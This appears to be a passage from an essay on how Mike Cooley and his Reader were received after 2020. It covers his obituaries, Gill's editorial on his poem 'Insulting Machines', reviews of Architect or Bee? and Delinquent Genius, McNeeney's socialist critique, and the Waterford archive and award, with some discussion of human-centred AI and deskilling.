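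Definitions that sound like Cooley's are often about performance rather than skill. *Human-Centered Human-AI Interaction (HC-HAII)* (2025) describes systems that "amplify, augment, and enhance human performance" and stay under human control, however much they do on their own. A system can improve what people achieve while using it and still weaken their skill, meaning what they can do without it. The Polish doctors may well have found more growths with the software than they ever had before, which would mean it enhanced their performance. It would still fail Cooley's test if it caused their unaided results to fall.

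Guest's own scheme is closer to Cooley's thinking. It sorts the relationships between people and technology into beneficial enhancement, neutral replacement and harmful displacement. According to a chart in the preprint, Guest (2025), enhancement typically goes with reskilling and displacement with deskilling. The category depends on the user as well as the device. A calculator is harmless to an adult who can already add, but it lets a child avoid learning how.

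Guest then classes using large language models to write essays as displacement, harmful and deskilling, without making the allowance made for calculators. By the same reasoning, a student who submits a model's essay should fall into a different category from an experienced writer who asks a model to find flaws in a finished draft. Cooley's test easily separates the two, because the student gets no practice at writing, while the writer has already done the work.

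Guest cites none of Cooley's writings, although four of the paper's 188 references are articles from *AI & Society*, the journal Cooley chaired. Guest does cite *Computer Power and Human Reason: From Judgment to Calculation*, a 1976 book by the computer scientist Joseph Weizenbaum, and Cooley used its subtitle as the title of his 2007 article. The resemblance therefore probably comes from shared reading, including Marx, whom both quote.

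One of Guest's examples shows a gap in Cooley's test. In 1931 Mrs Mary Smith woke the dockers of Limehouse, in London, with a peashooter, and the alarm clock automated her trade. Guest counts this as neutral replacement. The clock would also pass Cooley's test, because a docker who bought one lost no skill. But the test covers only a technology's users, so it leaves out the clock's effect on Mrs Smith.

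## How the book and its author were read after 2020

The Reader seems to have done little to make Cooley better known, and Guest wrote at length about human-centred AI without citing him. The book appears to have had no independent review, although a labour or Irish journal that keeps its reviews offline may have printed one. The praise on the Spokesman Books page comes from Palmer and Gill, who introduced the book. The timing cannot have helped, since Britain entered its first pandemic lockdown in March 2020, and newspapers seldom review reprinted essays anyway. Gill (2019) had written three pages about *Delinquent Genius* for *AI & Society*, but the journal does not seem to have published a separate piece on the Reader.

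The few later mentions also come from people close to Cooley. Palmer gave the Reader one sentence in an obituary, Gill cited it in his 2022 editorial, and SETU counts it as part of the trilogy. None of them evaluates the individual essays. Most of the evidence of how people read Cooley in these years is therefore about his life and his other two Spokesman books.

### The obituaries

The *Guardian* published Palmer's obituary of Cooley on 17 September 2020, thirteen days after Cooley's death. Palmer emphasises Cooley's influence on people who want a "sustainable, green and socially just economy", and his belief that technology and human skill should strengthen each other. He recalls that workers at one Lucas plant developed a portable life-support system for ambulances after realising that 30 per cent of people who die of heart attacks do so before they reach intensive care. He also admits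 that the Lucas campaign failed, and attributes this to a lack of government backing and the decline of union power.

Palmer tells readers that he worked with Cooley at the Greater London Enterprise Board, but not that he wrote the foreword to the Reader.

His green emphasis has a sound basis in the ideas of Cooley's time. Adrian Smith's essay for the STEPS Centre reprints sixteen criteria from the movement for socially useful production of the late 1970s and early 1980s. Under these criteria, products should be repairable, their manufacture should conserve energy and materials, and their disposal should do no lasting ecological harm. Cooley's twenty-year car engine would have met most of the sixteen.

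The Irish Times remembered Cooley as a "champion of human-centred innovation" but did not mention the Reader. Michael D. Higgins, then President of Ireland, called him one of the finest Irish scientists. Larry Stapleton, who directs a research centre at Waterford, predicted that people would see him as "one of a few prophets" of today's automated civilisation. Cooley's warnings about skilled office work were more prophetic than his forecast of shift work for designers.

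*Obituary*, Brian Parkin's tribute for the group Revolutionary Socialism in the 21st Century, is the most political portrait of Cooley. Parkin first met him in 1968 at a union school for young members, where Cooley, a quiet man in a crumpled suit, explained how Vietnam and the unrest in France related to their own jobs. According to Parkin, Cooley had left the British Communist Party because he found it increasingly undemocratic, and then helped found a Maoist one. Palmer and The Irish Times leave this out, which makes the Cooley they describe easier for a university or a head of state to honour.

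Parkin puts union democracy first. In 1972 the Trades Union Congress and the Communist Party wanted the government to nationalise the Upper Clyde shipyards. Cooley, quoting the Irish socialist James Connolly, told his union's conference that the state already owned the police, the army and the hangman, and none of them was socialist. He supported nationalisation only under workers' control. This fits his view of machinery, because a turner who still spends the day loading tapes is no better off under a new owner.

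Parkin says that union officials and the Labour government were indifferent to the Lucas Plan mainly because it came from ordinary members. That cannot be the whole explanation, because his own Socialist Workers Party was no keener. Its industrial organiser dismissed the plan as "utopian" and discouraged him from taking part, though he stayed in the network.

Parkin does not mention the Reader either. He and Palmer quote the same two passages, so one of them had probably read the other's piece. In one passage Cooley compares missile guidance with the neglect of blind people, and in the other he denies that further deskilling is inevitable. Both passages come from the other two books in the trilogy.

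In the Right Livelihood Foundation's tribute, reposted on the peace-studies website Transcend, director Ole von Uexkull credited Cooley with "a tremendous impact on the modern British workers' movement". This claim is hard to reconcile with Palmer's account of a failed campaign and weakening unions. The tributes show a lasting influence on individual trade unionists, but they name no British union that adopted Cooley's approach to choosing machinery.

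### Gill and "Insulting Machines"

Gill's tribute, an editorial called "Strange affair of man with the machine", came out in *AI & Society* in October 2020. It opens with four lines from Cooley's poem "Insulting Machines". In these lines, people create devices that then create them, gaze into technology like Narcissus and turn from participants into victims. Gill then discusses the danger of confusing calculation with judgement.

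Cooley published the poem in 2013 beside another, "A Grand Tour", about the workshops of his childhood in Tuam. In it, a blacksmith's customers imagine aloud the gates they want, and he settles the number of twirls and leaves with them. The O'Rourke carpenters make each door to fit its crooked frame, then come back three months later to adjust it. Read with "A Grand Tour", the lines that Gill chose are about losing a particular way of working that Cooley had watched as a boy, though on their own they sound like despair about technology in general.

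The lines Gill quotes also leave out the employer. In Cooley's essays on the drawing office, managers buy the equipment and designers suffer the consequences, but in these lines "we" both make the devices and give in to them. Cooley as Parkin describes him would have asked who "we" were. An apologist for a multinational appears later in the poem, but a reader who knew only Gill's extract would not guess that Cooley had spent years fighting one company.

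Elsewhere in the poem, Cooley asks whether a machine's superior calculus would pass "the Sullenberger Hudson river test". Chesley Sullenberger landed an airliner on the Hudson in 2009 after birds knocked out its engines. Cooley evidently meant that no calculation could replace the pilot's judgement. But the aircraft's computers helped Sullenberger by guarding against a stall during the descent, so the landing is a better example of the partnership Cooley wanted than of a contest between human and machine.

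Gill was more hopeful a few years earlier. Gill (2016) gives the same warning about judgement, but says that combining human skill with a machine's ability to calculate can produce "much enhanced productivity" as well as richer expertise.

### Reviews of the other two books

The Spokesman edition of *Architect or Bee?* came out while Britain was arguing about whether to replace its Trident nuclear submarines. *How technology can make us masters of our own destiny*, Green's review in the socialist daily the *Morning Star*, called Cooley "ahead of his time" and recommended the Lucas Plan to unions worried about Trident jobs. Orlando Hill, who reviewed the book for the socialist website Counterfire, had heard of it at a meeting to prepare a demonstration against Trident, where people asked how scrapping the submarines would affect employment. Because of that debate, these readers wanted an example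 of arms workers proposing something else to make, and Cooley's analysis of computer-aided design hardly mattered for that purpose.

*Architect or Bee?* (2016), a blog post by a Green Party trade unionist, describes the book's launch. About thirty people came to the Trades Union Congress headquarters on 6 April, a large minority of them from the Campaign for Nuclear Disarmament and associated groups. Frances O'Grady, the Congress's general secretary, spoke about why it was important for workers and managements to consult each other over what to produce and how. This is a mild version of Cooley's position. The Lucas stewards had written their own plan, which management could have rejected even after consulting them.

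Smith's essay is about *Delinquent Genius*, which he values most for insisting that people choose between technologies democratically. He says that academics already take for granted that technology and society shape each other, but that Cooley differs in wanting to turn such concerns into problems an engineer can solve. Smith concedes that the work on human-centred manufacturing did not produce the democratic workplaces its designers had hoped for, though it informed research on how people interact with computers.

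Smith repeats an analogy from Rosenbrock to explain why that failure does not settle the argument. Walkers in the Lushai Hills take the right-hand path at every fork. In the evening they look down, see how high they have climbed and decide that the right-hand path must be the only way up, although the left-hand paths might have taken them just as high through better country. This is a good answer to anyone who treats the success of the tape-driven lathe as proof that it was the best design. But it gives no reason to think the alternative was better, and some alternatives fail.

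Smith's other defence comes from the sociologist Donald MacKenzie, who wrote that attempts like the Lucas Plan improve people's understanding of technical change whether or not they succeed. By trying to build something different, the stewards learned who could stop them. That knowledge is useful to scholars, but it was probably little comfort to workers who lost their jobs.

### A sceptical socialist

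The most searching criticism, B. K. McNeeney's *Book Review* for the World Socialist Movement, is much older than the Reader. It reviews the 1980 edition of *Architect or Bee?* and dates from soon after Lucas dismissed Cooley. McNeeney found the book "tantalizing, awkward but informative" and complained that Cooley never explained whether or how a socialist society could use the new technology.

McNeeney imagines a computer-controlled system producing a component at the limit of what its program can handle. A craftsman can say only that it doesn't look right, while the programmers can print out masses of technical argument to prove that it will work. The component may run for several years before it fails and proves the craftsman correct, but somebody has to decide before then. Workers' control does not solve this problem, because a workforce can vote for the wrong component, and the side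 with the printouts will usually win the debate.

Cooley's operator-programmed lathe avoids some of these disputes because the turner both plans the cut and knows the metal. It is a less useful model for an aircraft or a power station, where no one person has all the relevant skills. McNeeney's remedy is to try the technology and abandon it if it does not work. That might be enough for a faulty component, but it is risky when the technology damages skill, because the people who remember the old method may have retired by the time anyone wants to go back.

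McNeeney also accuses Cooley of "howlers" about Russia, where Cooley thought a socialist revolution had gone wrong because Lenin introduced Taylor's methods. The complaint is partly sectarian, since the World Socialist Movement denied that Russia had ever been socialist. But it is also partly justified, because one management technique is a weak explanation for the course of Soviet history.

In the same review, McNeeney says that Cooley first believed computers were neutral and that capitalism merely misused them, and only later decided that a society's technology is part of its politics. If so, the earliest essays in the Reader, which begins in 1972, may take a position that "The Myth of the Moral Neutrality of Technology" rejects.

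### The archive and award at Waterford

Cooley's family gave his papers to Waterford Institute of Technology, now part of SETU, while he was alive. The collection has more than 1,400 items, including drawings, letters and cassette tapes. SETU's *Professor Mike Cooley Collection* (2024), a guide for researchers, says that no digital copies are available online and that visitors must request material in advance. Anyone trying to trace the union report behind Cooley's figure of 1,900 for the pace of design work would probably have to start by visiting the collection.

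The donation led to a research laboratory, which SETU's *INSYTE-Cooley Research Lab* describes as a partnership between the university library and Stapleton's research centre, with members from engineering, business, education and the humanities. The laboratory is digitising the archive through a "human-centred, bottom-up approach" (SETU, 2026). Presumably the librarians and the archive's users help decide how the digital version works, instead of accepting whatever a software supplier provides. This is an apt use of Cooley's ideas, and a fairly easy one because a library does not have to compete on price.

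Cooley's family also pays for an annual award for people who make his work more accessible or better understood. The first, in 2025, went to Julia Veber and Melisa Adigüzel, students at the Ruhr University Bochum. SETU reports that they spent six weeks in Waterford in 2024 cataloguing, editing and translating his German material. Unlike most of the tributes, their work gave English readers something by Cooley himself to read. One result is an English text, now online, of a lecture he gave at Bochum in November 1985 on whether environmental technology, occupational safety and medical technology could relieve unemployment.

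Higgins received the 2026 award on 26 May for his foreword to *Delinquent Genius* and a 2021 speech about Cooley. He too was a friend of Cooley's. SETU's *About Professor Michael Cooley* calls them childhood friends, but that is probably a mistake, since Higgins was seven years younger and grew up in County Clare.

In his 2021 speech *The Legacy of Mike Cooley*, President Higgins of Ireland told a conference inspired by Cooley that Cooley had pioneered what people now call a just transition. The term usually means moving to a low-carbon economy while protecting workers in the old industries. The Lucas stewards were trying to avoid redundancy and arms work rather than cut carbon emissions, so the term fits their method better than their aim. They asked what else they could make with their skills and machines while they still had both. Workers at a coal-fired power station could usefully ask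 the same question several years before it closes.

Higgins also used Cooley's name in arguments about public policy. In the Irish Times article *Social cohesion at risk as economy moves towards carbon neutrality, Higgins warns*, he says that human-centred, socially useful production can become a leading focus of research "if we choose it to be". An Irish president does not control research budgets, so the choice was up to ministers and companies.
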